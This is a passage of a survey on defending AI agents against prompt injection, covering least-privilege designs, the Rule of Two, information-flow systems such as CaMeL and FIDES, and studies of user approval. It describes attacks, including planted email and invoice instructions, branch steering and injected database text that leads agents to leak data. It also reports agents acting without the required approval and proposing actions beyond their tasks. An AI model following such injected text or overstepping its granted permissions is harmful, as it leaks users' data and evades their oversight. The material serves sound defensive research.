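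There is less evidence for Conseca. In its test, a planted email asked the agent to forward messages about security flaws to an employee. Without limits, the agent did so even when its task was to sort mail. With Conseca, it could forward them only when the user had asked it to perform the tasks in urgent emails. The agent completed two fewer of the 20 tasks with Conseca than without limits, about the same drop as with a fixed rule that only prohibited deletion. According to UMass' *Bagdasarian's Contextual Agent Security Adopted in Google Cloud Gemini Enterprise*, Google Cloud now uses the design to check agents' tool calls against the user's intent. That suggests the design is practical, but doesn't show how many attacks it stops.

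### Letting the agent weigh privilege

MiniScope finds the smallest permissions for a plan but doesn't look for a plan that needs fewer. In October 2026, Parkinson and colleagues proposed showing the model what each choice would cost in privilege. Under their "elastic least privilege", an agent has a small permanent set of permissions and borrows others for limited periods. Each borrowed permission uses up a budget at a rate of

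s × h × w

units per minute. The weight w could be 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administration. The factor h starts at 1 and grows with repeated requests. The factor s increases as the session approaches a forbidden combination of properties. If the combination has three properties and the session already has two, s is 3, so permission to write costs 9 units per minute. The model can return a permission early to save budget. When the budget runs out, the software that issues the permissions withdraws everything borrowed.

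The budget and the ban on forbidden combinations work even if the model ignores the costs, as long as the agent can act only through the software that enforces them. This condition is hard to meet because a tool may have its own credentials. In an illustrative simulated attack, the ban prevented the agent from publishing private code, while the budget only limited how much code it could read and for how long.

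Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, tested the part of limiting permissions that depends on the model. They gave eight models 544 scenarios. Each scenario had three ordinary tools and three that were more powerful, and any of the six could do the job. For example, an agent could change an employee's manager through the normal personnel system or by writing directly to the database. The ordinary tools failed temporarily the first time the agent called them.

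Labels showing each tool's privilege reduced premature use of powerful tools by up to 19.3 percentage points. Labels about response time did not have this effect, so the extra text alone does not explain the reduction. However, most models still used a powerful tool, only later. Adding a short prompt instruction to use the least privilege helped more. In the best case, the share of scenarios completed without a powerful tool rose from 18.8% to 51.1%. These tests did not include an attacker, and an attacker influencing a model has no reason to make it avoid powerful tools. The labels could even help the compromised model identify sensitive resources.

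### Keeping credentials away from the agent

A separate program can hold the user's passwords and tokens and use them on the agent's behalf. In MiniScope, the agent receives only a session token. MiniScope checks each call and forwards it to the service with the user's credentials. If the agent had the credentials, it could submit a harmless plan and then contact the service directly.

Noyan argues in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* that an agent can't misuse a credential that isn't in its context, however cleverly it reasons. Keeping credentials out of the context would remove the danger from keys in environment variables, which Goel's agent read in every run, and would prevent an attacker from copying a credential and using it after the task. A program that has to give out a credential can choose one that expires soon, as Amazon Web Services recommends in *AGENTSEC03-BP03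 Implement least privilege with dynamic boundaries*.

Hiding a credential from an agent doesn't limit what the agent can do with the access it gives. If a password manager fills in a login form, the agent never receives the password, but it can use the whole account once it is logged in. An intermediary that accepts any request from the agent is another confused deputy. Zhou and Zhang describe a stricter design called SUDP, in which the user approves a standard description of one operation, and the program that holds the credentials carries out only that operation. This protects the user much better, but the user has to approve every operation.

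### The Rule of Two

Meta's Rule of Two limits which properties an agent can combine in one session. As Parkinson and colleagues apply it, an agent may have at most two of these three: handling untrusted input, having access to sensitive data, and being able to change things or communicate externally. The last property is broader than its counterpart in Willison's lethal trifecta, the ability to send data out, because it also includes actions such as deleting a file.

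| Task | Untrusted input | Sensitive data | Change or outside communication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check an invoice in a connected mailbox | Yes | Yes | No |
| Pay that invoice | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Answer customers' emails from company records | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Book a trip around the user's calendar | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Move private code into a public project in response to bug reports | Yes | Yes | Yes |

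Checking an invoice complies with the rule if the agent can't send or change anything. The other tasks break it, although they are among the more useful things an agent could do. The rule is strict, but it identifies the tasks that need extra protection.

Splitting such a task between two sessions may help. One session could read the invoice and pass only the amount and the account number to the other, which would make the payment. However, Parkinson and colleagues warn that a new session achieves nothing if it acquires the same properties again. They would require either the owner's approval for the exception or a trusted step that cleans the information before it reaches the second session.

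A strict format is not enough for that step. In Zhou and Zhang's example, a source can answer only "yes" or "no" when asked whether a draft is ready for release, but that answer could decide whether confidential data leaves the company. Similarly, an account number can have the right format and still belong to a thief, so the paying session would need to compare it with an account the user had already confirmed.

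The rule also depends on developers correctly identifying an agent's properties. If they overlook one way for data to leave, such as images in the agent's answer, an agent that appears to have two properties has all three. Hostile text can still lead an agent with only two of the properties to give a false answer.

### Can an agent misuse what it was rightly given?

Capabilities would have protected Hardy's compiler because its own code determined what it wrote to each file. A language model has no such fixed purpose, so someone can persuade an agent to misuse the access it has. This is the main objection to using capabilities to protect agents, since they only limit what an agent can reach.

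Suppose a user lets an agent read one contract and email the supplier. The supplier's invoice contains an instruction to quote the contract's confidential terms in the email. The agent needs no further permission to do this, because it reads the right file and writes to the right address, and only the content of the email is wrong.

Shi and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues both acknowledge this limit. MiniScope doesn't prevent misuse within a scope the user has granted, and Progent doesn't cover attacks that stay within the permissions a task needs, such as persuading a shopping agent to prefer the attacker's product. Shi and colleagues also removed two AgentDojo tests in which the attacker steers the agent to a different hotel, arguing that the same false information would fool a person too. That is a fair reason to exclude the tests, but it means the 1.0% result doesn't measure such attacks.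 In the ASB tests, most of the attacks that still succeeded used tools that closely resembled the ones the task needed.

Capabilities reduce the possible loss, but they don't help if the attacker wants the one contract the agent can read.

A second reply is to narrow the capabilities. The user could permit the agent to email one particular summary to one person. The agent then couldn't put anything else in the email, but the user would have to see the summary before granting the permission. Narrower capabilities require the user to make more of the decision in advance and let the agent do less on its own.

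Capabilities protect an agent well if they don't let it do anything seriously harmful, for example if it can check an invoice but can't send anything. They protect it much less if its task includes writing freely to other people.

### Permitted steps that add up to something forbidden

The contract example also shows that two acceptable permissions can be dangerous together. A check that evaluates each call separately would let the agent read the contract and then send the email. Conseca has this weakness because it evaluates each action without accounting for earlier ones. Tsai and Bagdasarian note that an agent could flood an inbox by sending many emails that are each harmless on their own.

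The problem grows when several agents work together. In an example from Zhou and Zhang, a user authorises the purchase of one item, and the agent passes the job to two others, each with permission to buy one. Each stays within its own limit, but together they buy two. A retry can have the same result if the first order went through but the confirmation never arrived. Microsoft's *Least privilege for AI agents identity access and tool binding* (2026) warns that agents can chain actions across systems without any one person approving each step, so a single wrong setting may have wider effects. Surapani and colleagues consider limiting combined actions one of the main unsolved problems in authorising agents.

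Companies can look for dangerous combinations of permissions before deployment. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) proposes examining how permissions held by different agents could combine across an organisation. This can show which combinations need an approval step or a redesign, but not whether an agent will use those permissions together.

Software can also keep a record while the agent works. When agents share a limit, Zhou and Zhang suggest that each agent reserve an item before buying it. The system has to check the remaining quantity and reserve the item in one indivisible step, or two agents could claim the last one. Every retry should use the same identifier, so the shop can recognise a repeated order. The identifier is less useful if an agent responds to a failure by changing its plan, because it may place a different order that the shop can't match to the first.

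To prevent data leaks, Parkinson and colleagues propose that the session's properties persist after the agent gives up the permissions that caused them. An agent that had read a private file still couldn't publish anything after giving up access to it, because the contents might remain in its context. This rule also blocks harmless work. After reading the contract, the agent couldn't send the supplier even a one-line question about the invoice, because the record shows what the agent has read but not whether the email contains any of it.

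## Tracking where data came from and where it may go

To let an agent email a supplier without leaking a contract it has read, software has to track where the words in the email came from. Information-flow control attempts this by labeling each piece of data with its source and who may receive it. Anything derived from that data inherits its labels, and software checks them before a tool runs. The underlying mathematics dates from the 1970s.

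### Labels for trust and secrecy

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, work from Microsoft, apply the method to agents. Every piece of data has two labels:

- **Integrity** is either trusted (T) or untrusted (U). The user's request is trusted, and an email from outside is not.
- **Confidentiality** is either public or secret in the simplest version. A more useful version lists the people who may read the data.

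When software mixes data, the result takes the stricter label. Anything derived from both trusted and untrusted data is untrusted. For confidentiality, only people who may read all the ingredients may read the result. Suppose the user and their manager may read a budget, while the user and a supplier may read a quotation. Only the user may read a summary of both. With ⊔ as the symbol for combining labels:

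T ⊔ U = U

{user, manager} ⊔ {user, supplier} = {user}

Language models make data harder to track because any part of the context may affect any part of the output. Costa and colleagues therefore give the output the combined label of everything in the context. Once an ordinary agent has read one untrusted email, every tool call it writes afterwards is untrusted too.

### The two rules

Let f be the agent's choice of tool and a₁, …, aₙ the inputs to that tool. I(x) is the integrity label of x, and S(x) is the set of people who may read x. The choice of tool needs its own label because text in the context can influence the choice.

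1. **Untrusted data may not decide a consequential action.** The software runs a consequential call, such as a payment, only if I(f) ⊔ I(a₁) ⊔ … ⊔ I(aₙ) = T.
2. **Secret data may not reach an outsider.** If the call sends a to a set of recipients R, the software runs it only if R ⊆ S(a), meaning that every recipient may read a.

An injected instruction to forward the user's mail to a stranger breaks both rules. The second rule alone would stop that leak, but it wouldn't stop an injection that deletes a file. If the agent followed only the first rule, it could still send a confidential file to an outsider at the user's request, though the user may well have intended that.

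The rules stop attacks on an ordinary agent but also prevent much of its work. Costa and colleagues tested variants of the rules on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. No real attack succeeded, but the share of tasks the agent completed fell from 98.8% to 37.5% for banking and from 93.3% to 20.0% for Slack. The agent had to read outside text to do these tasks, and the rules then stopped it from acting.

### One model plans and another reads

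Willison proposed a way around this in 2023, which he called the Dual LLM pattern. One model plans the work and can call tools, but never sees untrusted text. A second model reads the untrusted text but has no tools. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise some meeting notes and send the summary to a colleague:

1. The planning model writes a call that fetches the notes. The software stores them under a name, such as `notes`, and gives the planning model only the name.
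2. The planning model requests a summary of `notes`. The software passes the text to the reading model and stores the answer as `summary`.
3. The planning model writes a call that sends `summary` to the colleague whose address the user supplied.

If the notes contain hostile instructions, the reading model may follow them, but it can only return a bad summary. The planning model never reads those instructions, so they can't change which tool it calls or who receives the email.

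### CaMeL: the plan as a program

Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues developed this idea into a system called CaMeL in 2025. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, describe how it works:

1. The planning model receives the user's request and descriptions of the tools. It writes the whole plan as a Python program before any tool runs.
2. A special interpreter runs the program. Where the plan needs something from untrusted text, the interpreter calls the reading model.
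3. The interpreter tags every value with its origin and permitted recipients, and tracks which values depend on which others.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter compares the tags with that tool's policy. A policy might forbid an email that contains private data if the recipient may not read it.

The CaMeL paper calls the tags "capabilities", but unlike Hardy's capabilities, they record restrictions on a value and don't grant a right to use anything.

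CaMeL's policies can go beyond the two general rules and require, for example, that an account number come from one particular source. The drawback, as Girrens and Wang (2026) point out in *SPA*, is that the protection depends on somebody writing each tool's policy correctly and completely.

The fixed plan stops most benchmark attacks by itself. Peters-Gill and colleagues switched off CaMeL's policies and ran 949 attacks per model on a version of AgentDojo that divides the work among several agents. Attacks on GPT-4.1 succeeded 36.1% of the time without CaMeL and 0.5% with it. GPT-5.5 resisted all of them without CaMeL, so this test can't show how much protection CaMeL would add for a strong recent model.

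The policy checks account for much of the downside. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks with the checks on and off. Some runs under attack did not finish, so the last column counts only those that did.

| Model | Policy checks | Tasks completed without an attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Off | 66.7% | 1 of 240 |
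| GPT-5.2 | On | 37.5% | 0 of 231 |
| MiMo-v2.5 | Off | 70.8% | 4 of 382 |
| MiMo-v2.5 | On | 37.5% | 0 of 357 |

In about two-thirds of the task and attack pairings, the attack needed a step that no sensible plan for the task would contain. For example, an attacker can't make a payment through a plan that only summarises recent transactions. But with the checks off, attackers could get around the fixed plan in one task. The user asked the agent to follow the instructions in a file, and the planning model wrote a loop that could run whichever tool the file named, so whoever wrote the file could decide what the agent did.

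Other tests also found that CaMeL completes few tasks. *AgentSys* (2026), which presents a competing system, reports that no attacks succeeded against CaMeL but that it completed only 29.97% of tasks. Some of the tasks it failed are ones that a secure agent should refuse, such as paying whatever account a document names. CaMeL is also expensive to run. According to *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), the median AgentDojo task took 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens with CaMeL as without a defence. It makes more work for developers too. The planning model has to write code for a tool's output before seeing any, so Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add a description of the output format to every tool.

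### FIDES: hiding only what it must

FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built, lets the planning model keep making decisions during the task. The model can see trusted results as they arrive. The software replaces a result with a name only if showing the result would make the context less trusted.

FIDES can also restrict the reading model's answers to a fixed format. Suppose a user asks the agent to check three new emails for a meeting request and, if there is one, add the meeting to the calendar:

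1. The agent fetches the emails, and the software hides their text.
2. The reading model answers whether they contain a meeting request. The software accepts only yes or no.
3. The planning model sees the answer. If it is yes, the reading model extracts the date, time and participants into another hidden value.
4. The planning model passes that value to the calendar tool.

The answer in step 2 is untrusted, but a single yes or no cannot contain an instruction. FIDES records the answer's format in the label, so a policy can accept a yes or no where it would reject free text. Accepting one is reasonable for a low-stakes step such as adding a calendar entry.

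The AgentDojo results below are for GPT-4o. The last column leaves out cases that the benchmark counted as successful attacks but Costa and colleagues judged were not.

| Agent | Workspace tasks | Travel tasks | Banking tasks | Slack tasks | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% | 152 |
| Ordinary, with checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% | 0 |
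| FIDES, no checks | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% | 21 |
| FIDES, with checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% | 0 |

FIDES depends on its checks more than CaMeL does. Without them, the planning model can open a hidden value and continue, which is how the 21 attacks succeeded. With the checks on, FIDES completed more tasks than the ordinary agent except in travel, where the policies let many tools run even after the agent had read untrusted text. OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, made better use of the hidden values and completed more tasks.

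### Paying the invoice

Suppose the user now wants the agent to pay the supplier's invoice if the total matches the agreed price of €1,200. A plan in CaMeL's style could look like this:

```
invoice = read_attachment("invoice.pdf")
total   = ask_reader(invoice, "total due")
account = ask_reader(invoice, "account number")
if total == 1200:
    pay(account, total)
```

The steps and the figure 1200 come from the user and are trusted, but the values `total` and `account` come from the PDF and are not. Hidden instructions in the PDF can't make the agent search the user's mailbox because the plan contains no such step.

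But a thief could replace the account number on the invoice without adding any instructions, and this plan would send them the money. The payment tool's policy can prevent that by requiring an account number that came from the user or the user's saved payees. Under that policy, the interpreter refuses the call because `account` came from the PDF.

A better plan takes both inputs from trusted sources:

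```
invoice = read_attachment("invoice.pdf")
total   = ask_reader(invoice, "total due")
account = saved_payee("supplier")
if total == 1200:
    pay(account, 1200)
```

The PDF now affects only whether the agent pays. If hostile text makes the reading model report €1,200 when the invoice says €1,500, the supplier still receives only the agreed price. But the agent would pay a convincing invoice for goods that never arrived.

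Strictly speaking, even this plan breaks the first rule, because an untrusted total decides whether a payment happens. The user asked for that, so the policy needs an exception. Garby and colleagues call this an endorsement, an explicit step that marks a specific piece of untrusted data as trusted. Their agent, Randori, writes its endorsements into the plan before it reads any real data. Using GPT-5.2 with its checks on, Randori completed 75% of the banking tasks, twice CaMeL's share. This suggests that much of CaMeL's loss comes from lacking a good way to make exceptions.

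The labels also have to last as long as the data. Girrens and Wang describe a user who asks an agent to save an invoice's details on Monday and to pay the invoice on Tuesday. If the software saved the account number without its label, the check on Tuesday's payment would have no basis for rejecting it. Their system, SPA, stores the label with the value and shows the planning model only a description of what it has saved. In tests with several requests in a row, 0.2% of attacks succeeded. But SPA had no system of exceptions like Randori's, and it completed 29.0% of ordinary AgentDojo tasks with its checks on, compared with 53.0% with them off.

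### When the next step depends on the text

A fixed plan works best when the user's request already determines the steps. Costa and colleagues classified AgentDojo's tasks by whether the agent has to see the data before it can choose what to do. It has to in 5% of the workspace tasks and 10% of the travel tasks, but in more than 40% of the banking and Slack tasks.

CaMeL's planning model can write branches for some possibilities, but it can't react to something it didn't foresee. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that this caused most of the failed tasks. In some cases, one agent couldn't find the data for the requested machine or dates and returned data for something similar. The program that called the agent couldn't be changed by then, so it continued with the wrong data.

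The problem is worse for agents that operate a screen, because a cookie notice or login page may appear at any time. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), the planning model wrote branches for such events in advance. Its plans averaged about 40 branches, versus about 4 for AgentDojo. The system kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models on OSWorld, a test of ordinary computer tasks.

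Attackers can target any of these branches. Foerster and colleagues describe an advertisement that looks like a cookie notice. The plan already contains a step for closing cookie notices, so the agent clicks on the advertisement and lands on the attacker's site. They call this branch steering. The attacker uses a false fact to lead the agent down a branch the plan already allows, without adding any instruction or step.

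### COBRA: limits for every branch

Of the 2026 successors to CaMeL, COBRA has the strongest results against branch steering. Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks*, describe how it restricts each branch before the agent sees the screen:

1. The planning model writes a program with branches. If the task needs a critical value that neither the user nor an authorised source has supplied, COBRA asks the user for it.
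2. A second trusted step gives each branch its own limits, such as the websites, operations and values it may use.
3. The reading model reports what is on the screen. COBRA checks its choice of branch and the values it supplies against those limits.
4. Separate programs check every outgoing web request and MCP call, because a click alone doesn't reveal what it will do.

Zingrillo and colleagues built a benchmark for such attacks. The attacks succeeded 94.4% of the time against an ordinary agent and 89.5% of the time against the plain two-model design, but none of 199 attempts succeeded against COBRA. On tasks without an attack, COBRA kept 97% of the two-model design's performance.

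The benchmark behind the 0% counts an attack as successful only if the harmful action breaks the limits in force at that point, so a lie that stays within the limits doesn't count. The 97% compares COBRA with a design that already loses much of a leading model's performance. Still, in four other benchmarks, COBRA also stopped all 1,259 attacks of the kinds it was built to stop.

| | CaMeL | FIDES | COBRA |
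|---|---|---|---|
| When the model plans | Before the first tool call | Throughout the task | Before the first tool call |
| How the plan can adapt | Through branches written in advance | The model sees trusted results and chosen hidden values | Through branches written in advance |
| What the checks compare | Tags on values with each tool's policy | Labels with general rules | Branches, values and outgoing requests with limits for each branch |

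### False facts inside permitted data

Labels record where data came from, but not whether it is true. Two of 1,296 attacks on Randori succeeded, both on a task in which the user asked the agent to read a file and follow its payment instructions. The attacker had replaced the file's contents, and the plan had endorsed whatever the file contained. Without endorsements, the attacks failed, but the agent also couldn't pay a legitimate bill.

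Garby and colleagues report that the same task produced one of the two successful attacks in CaMeL's original evaluation, and that CaMeL's designers considered it outside the system's scope. The researchers see this as a general limit of information-flow control, since similar cases defeat several independent systems. *APPA* (2026), which describes another labelling system, acknowledges that a compromised sub-agent can pick a false value even from a list of permitted ones.

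### When the labels are wrong

The rules depend on the data being labelled correctly. In the FIDES evaluation, Costa and colleagues labelled a field untrusted if any AgentDojo attack used it. This is a fair way to test the rules, but it guaranteed that the labels were correct for those attacks. Someone labelling a real mailbox can't know which fields future attacks will use.

Labels may also need to distinguish between parts of one message. Costa and colleagues note that mail servers can authenticate a sender's address, so software might trust the address while treating the subject and body as untrusted. Labels can also go out of date. Zhou and Zhang give the example of a tool that starts forwarding data to an outside service while its name and inputs stay the same. A policy that was right for the old version would then allow a new disclosure.

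Even correct labels can disappear during a calculation. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL's interpreter treated untrusted text as trusted once a program had inserted it into a longer string. They also found a subtler leak, which occurs because CaMeL updates a variable's label only when the program changes the variable. If a secret determines whether a public variable changes, leaving it unchanged can reveal the secret, yet the variable keeps its public label.

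Garby and colleagues wrote a small programming language for agents and gave a computer-checked proof that its interpreter has no leaks of this kind. The proof covers only how labels spread through a program, so developers still have to label the original data correctly and put checks on the tools that matter.

Many existing tools don't supply labels. *APPA* lets a company introduce labels gradually by giving data from an unlabelled tool a partial label until an approved step finalizes it. No attack succeeded in 1,320 protected test runs.

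### Labels lost between agents

Labels can also disappear when one agent passes work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrated this with three agents that each ran CaMeL. The user asked for a summary of job applicants' details to be sent to a colleague, Julie, on Slack. An attacker had planted an instruction in the applicant database.

1. The database agent retrieved the records without letting its planning model read them.
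2. The main agent had its reading model summarise them, and the planted instruction survived in the summary.
3. The main agent put the summary into its message to the notification agent.
4. The notification agent treated the whole message as a trusted request from its user. It sent the summary to Julie and also emailed it to the attacker.

Each agent kept to its own plan. The untrusted text became trusted only because it arrived where the notification agent expected instructions.

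Their fix, multi-CaMeL, gives agents two separate channels. One carries instructions, which must not depend on any tool's output. The other carries tagged data, which the receiving agent's planning model can't read. Across five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and never with multi-CaMeL. On a separate set of industrial tasks, CaMeL reduced the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average, and multi-CaMeL by a further 3.2. The losses were smaller for the strongest models. All these tests ran without policy checks, which would probably lower the figures further.

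Odersky, Zhao and colleagues (2026) observe in *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* that labels are also lost once a value enters a model's context as plain text. Their system, TACIT, keeps secret data in a sealed container. The agent can write programs that process the contents, but a compiler rejects any program that could send them out. If the agent prints the data, the user sees the text and the agent sees only a placeholder. With this protection, neither of two models leaked a secret in 131 trials each. Without it, one model leaked in 8.4% of trials and the other in 1.5%.

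All these systems control both ends of the exchange. But when an agent emails a summary to another company, the message arrives without labels, and the recipient's software has to assign new ones.

### Who decides which flows are proper

Software can enforce a list of permitted readers, but somebody has to decide who is on it. For the AgentDojo emails, Costa and colleagues suggest listing the sender and the recipients. This is a sensible default, but it would stop an agent from forwarding an invoice to the user's accountant. It can also allow too much. If a manager emails a team that a colleague is ill so that they can cover her shifts, the list would let an agent mention the illness to any of them later, for instance while drafting a performance review.

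The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy, contextual integrity, explains what is wrong in both cases. She argues that information flows properly when it follows the norms of the setting in which people shared it. A norm has five elements: the sender, the recipient, the person the information is about, the type of information, and the terms on which it passes, such as in confidence. A list of permitted readers covers only the recipient. Under these norms, a patient may tell a doctor about an illness, but the doctor may not tell the patient's employer.

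On this view, the norms for where data may go come from the setting, such as a medical practice or a workplace, and from the law and the expectations of the people involved. Neither the agent nor the company that runs it has the right to set them. Users can make choices within those norms, such as which accountant receives their invoices, but they don't have full authority, because a mailbox also contains other people's information. Nothing written in a supplier's invoice can change the norms.

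*AirGapAgent* (Bagdasarian, Yi and colleagues, 2024) applies this theory to an assistant that holds a user's personal details and talks to outside services. An outsider could misrepresent the situation to make it seem appropriate to share more. With one such message, the share of private data protected by an agent based on Gemini Ultra fell from 94% to 45%. In the AirGapAgent design, a separate model first selects the details that the task requires, without seeing the outsider's messages. The model that talks to the outsider receives only those details. This agent protected 97% of the data under the same attack.

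As in CaMeL, the important decision comes before the agent reads any untrusted content. But a language model still determines what the task requires, and if it gets the norms of a clinic or an office wrong, the agent may release too much data even without an attacker.

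## Consent screens and approval requests

When rules can't settle whether an agent should read or send something, software can ask the user. A user typically consents once to a connection, for instance when linking a mailbox, and may later have to approve individual actions, such as sending a message. The user can click "Allow" in both cases, but has very different information in each.

### What a person can judge

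| | Consent for an account | Approval of one action |
|---|---|---|
| What the user sees | The app's name and the kinds of access it wants | A proposed action, sometimes with its recipient and content |
| What they can judge | Whether they trust the company and want it to have such access | Whether the action fits what they asked for |
| What they can't judge | Which items the agent will open later, and for which tasks | What led the agent to propose the action |

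An approval request comes after the agent has chosen a specific action, so the user could judge it more easily than a request to connect a whole account. But many approval requests show little information. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) says that some prompts contain only a question about whether to allow an action, and that most prompts in commercial products show a raw command on one line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but lets the agent run any code in the script.

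Even a detailed approval request can leave out what the user most needs to know. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an auditor only the summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoice rows into report.csv, then ask for permission to send that file to the auditor. The request doesn't mention the full rows, and the recipient is correct and the file name ordinary, so a careful user could easily approve it.

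Permission settings can also mislead users. For *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026. When set to "Needs approval", the Claude chatbot sometimes created an email draft without asking, and said it had inferred permission from the user's request. ChatGPT asked before such actions in ordinary chats, but its agent mode, which operates a remote browser, opened Gmail without asking. The companies may have changed this since.

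### Whether people read what they approve

Hossain and colleagues summarise studies of phones and computers from 2010 to 2013, which found that few people noticed or understood the permissions Android listed before installation, and that people tended to accept consent dialogs that looked familiar. Phones later began asking users the first time an app used a permission. *Android Permissions Remystified* (2015), a field study, proposed asking only when an app's access was likely to go against the user's expectations.

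The largest figures for agents come from a vendor, Anthropic. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of permission requests. An earlier company post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. Most requests probably concern harmless commands, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless.

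Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers is better evidence. The testers worked on coding tasks in a test environment, and at some point the text of one approval request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers had none of their own work at stake, but that was true throughout the session, so it doesn't explain the decline. Anthropic published the result to explain why it was replacing most approval requests with an automatic check.

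People outside the software industry also often approve agent actions they didn't ask for. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 of them supervised an agent through a simulated day of email and travel. Seven of the agent's 18 proposed actions went beyond its assigned tasks, and the 34 participants who decided on every action approved 40% of those seven. About 35% let the agent read private messages, and as many let it permanently delete an old timesheet. Not every approval was a mistake. For example, 88% allowed an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, which someone might welcome. Without that action, the approval rate was 32%.

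Hossain and colleagues tested whether better information helps. They randomly assigned each of 80 volunteers to see one of four kinds of request. Each person made 12 decisions, half of them about harmful actions.

| What the request showed | Harmful actions approved | Harmless actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact inputs to the tool | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
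| The inputs, the user's original limits and a log of every step | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, organised around the action's overall effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

In the auditor example, the last version would show that the agent built the attachment from raw invoice rows, along with the user's instruction to send only totals. Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. The further gain from organising them is uncertain, since the 95% interval for the adjusted difference ran from 19.7 percentage points fewer harmful approvals to 3.8 more. The participants had more reason to be alert than most users, because half of the requests they saw were harmful.

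Interviews suggest that people who work with agents think about these decisions. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. The practitioners considered an action's risk, whether it fitted the task, and where the agent was running, but they examined requests less closely when they were short of time or trusted the agent. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) compared how 22 people dealt with manipulative websites alone and while overseeing an agent. Hossain and colleagues report that overseeing the agent helped people avoid manipulation but also narrowed their attention and added to their mental load.

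### Approving a class of actions

An access control gadget avoids a separate request by treating the user's click on a button as permission. That doesn't work when the agent chooses the item, so developers have looked for other ways to ask less often, such as letting the user decide about a whole class of actions in advance.

Yan tested this with 35 of the participants. Before the simulated day began, they chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. These rules reduced the average number of requests from 18 to 10.9. However, participants chose "ask" for 81% of the rules, which postponed the decision, and then approved 67% of the unrequested actions they were asked about.

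That rate isn't directly comparable with the 40% among people who decided every action, because anyone who had chosen "never" didn't see those requests. But 60% of the unrequested actions went ahead in the group that set rules, counting automatic decisions. Yan also recruited some of this group after random assignment had ended, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that people will be stricter if they write their own rules. Perhaps setting rules made them feel that the agent was already under control.

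A standing approval can also be too broad. According to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created a standing rule for shell commands by June 2026. Many of these rules allowed any command that starts a programming language such as Python, which is practically permission to run anything.

Approving a plan gives the user more context than approving a category. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they see but only 3% of individual permission requests. They evidently read the plans, although they may reject many because they want the work done differently, not because they spot a danger. Plan approval protects the user only if the agent can't depart from the plan after reading hostile content.

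Brigham and colleagues built Janus in 2026 to compare ways of involving users in permission decisions. Zhou and Zhang explain that it first applies the user's standing rules, then passes any tool call those rules don't approve to a permission assistant, which can consult the user. The assistant can turn one answer into a broader rule. Yan reports that in a test with simulated users, a rule that suited one case didn't always suit a later one. For example, a user who lets an agent send one invoice to their accountant may not want it to send their medical bills there too.

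### Predicting the answer

Software can also learn from a user's earlier answers and decide similar requests for them. *The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions* (2017) describes a system that did this for Android with 95% accuracy, making a quarter as many errors as asking once and reusing the answer. The system asked the user when its confidence was low.

In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to agents. They recruited 205 people to train an imaginary assistant and asked each 20 questions about sharing data. Five of the questions included data that the task didn't need. For each item, participants could agree or refuse, either permanently or just once.

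Participants shared unnecessary data 78% of the time when they believed the task needed it, and about 38% of the time even when they had correctly judged it unnecessary. No participant made the right choice for every item.

To predict these choices, Wu and colleagues gave a language model a person's earlier decisions, personal details such as age range and attitude to privacy, and recommendations based on people who had made similar choices. Its accuracy was 66.9% with no earlier decisions, 77.7% with decisions from one to four tasks, and 85.1% with the full history. Always predicting that the person would share would have been right 69.3% of the time.

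The model granted 15.2% of the requests that people wanted to refuse and refused 14.8% of those they wanted to grant. A thousand decisions with the study's mix of answers would include about 47 wrongful disclosures and 103 wrongful refusals. A wrongful refusal may only interrupt the task, but nobody can undo a disclosure. The model's accuracy rose to 94.4% on the 25.9% of cases in which it was most confident. If it decided only those cases, it would make about 15 errors in a thousand requests, and the user would still have to answer 741.

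The test left out every answer that applied just once, so it covered only choices that people were willing to make permanent, which may be easier to predict. Accurate predictions can also be bad for the user, since a model that learns from people who share too much will repeat their mistake. Salerno and colleagues also warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue, so software shouldn't treat them as a stable preference.

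### Binding approval to one operation

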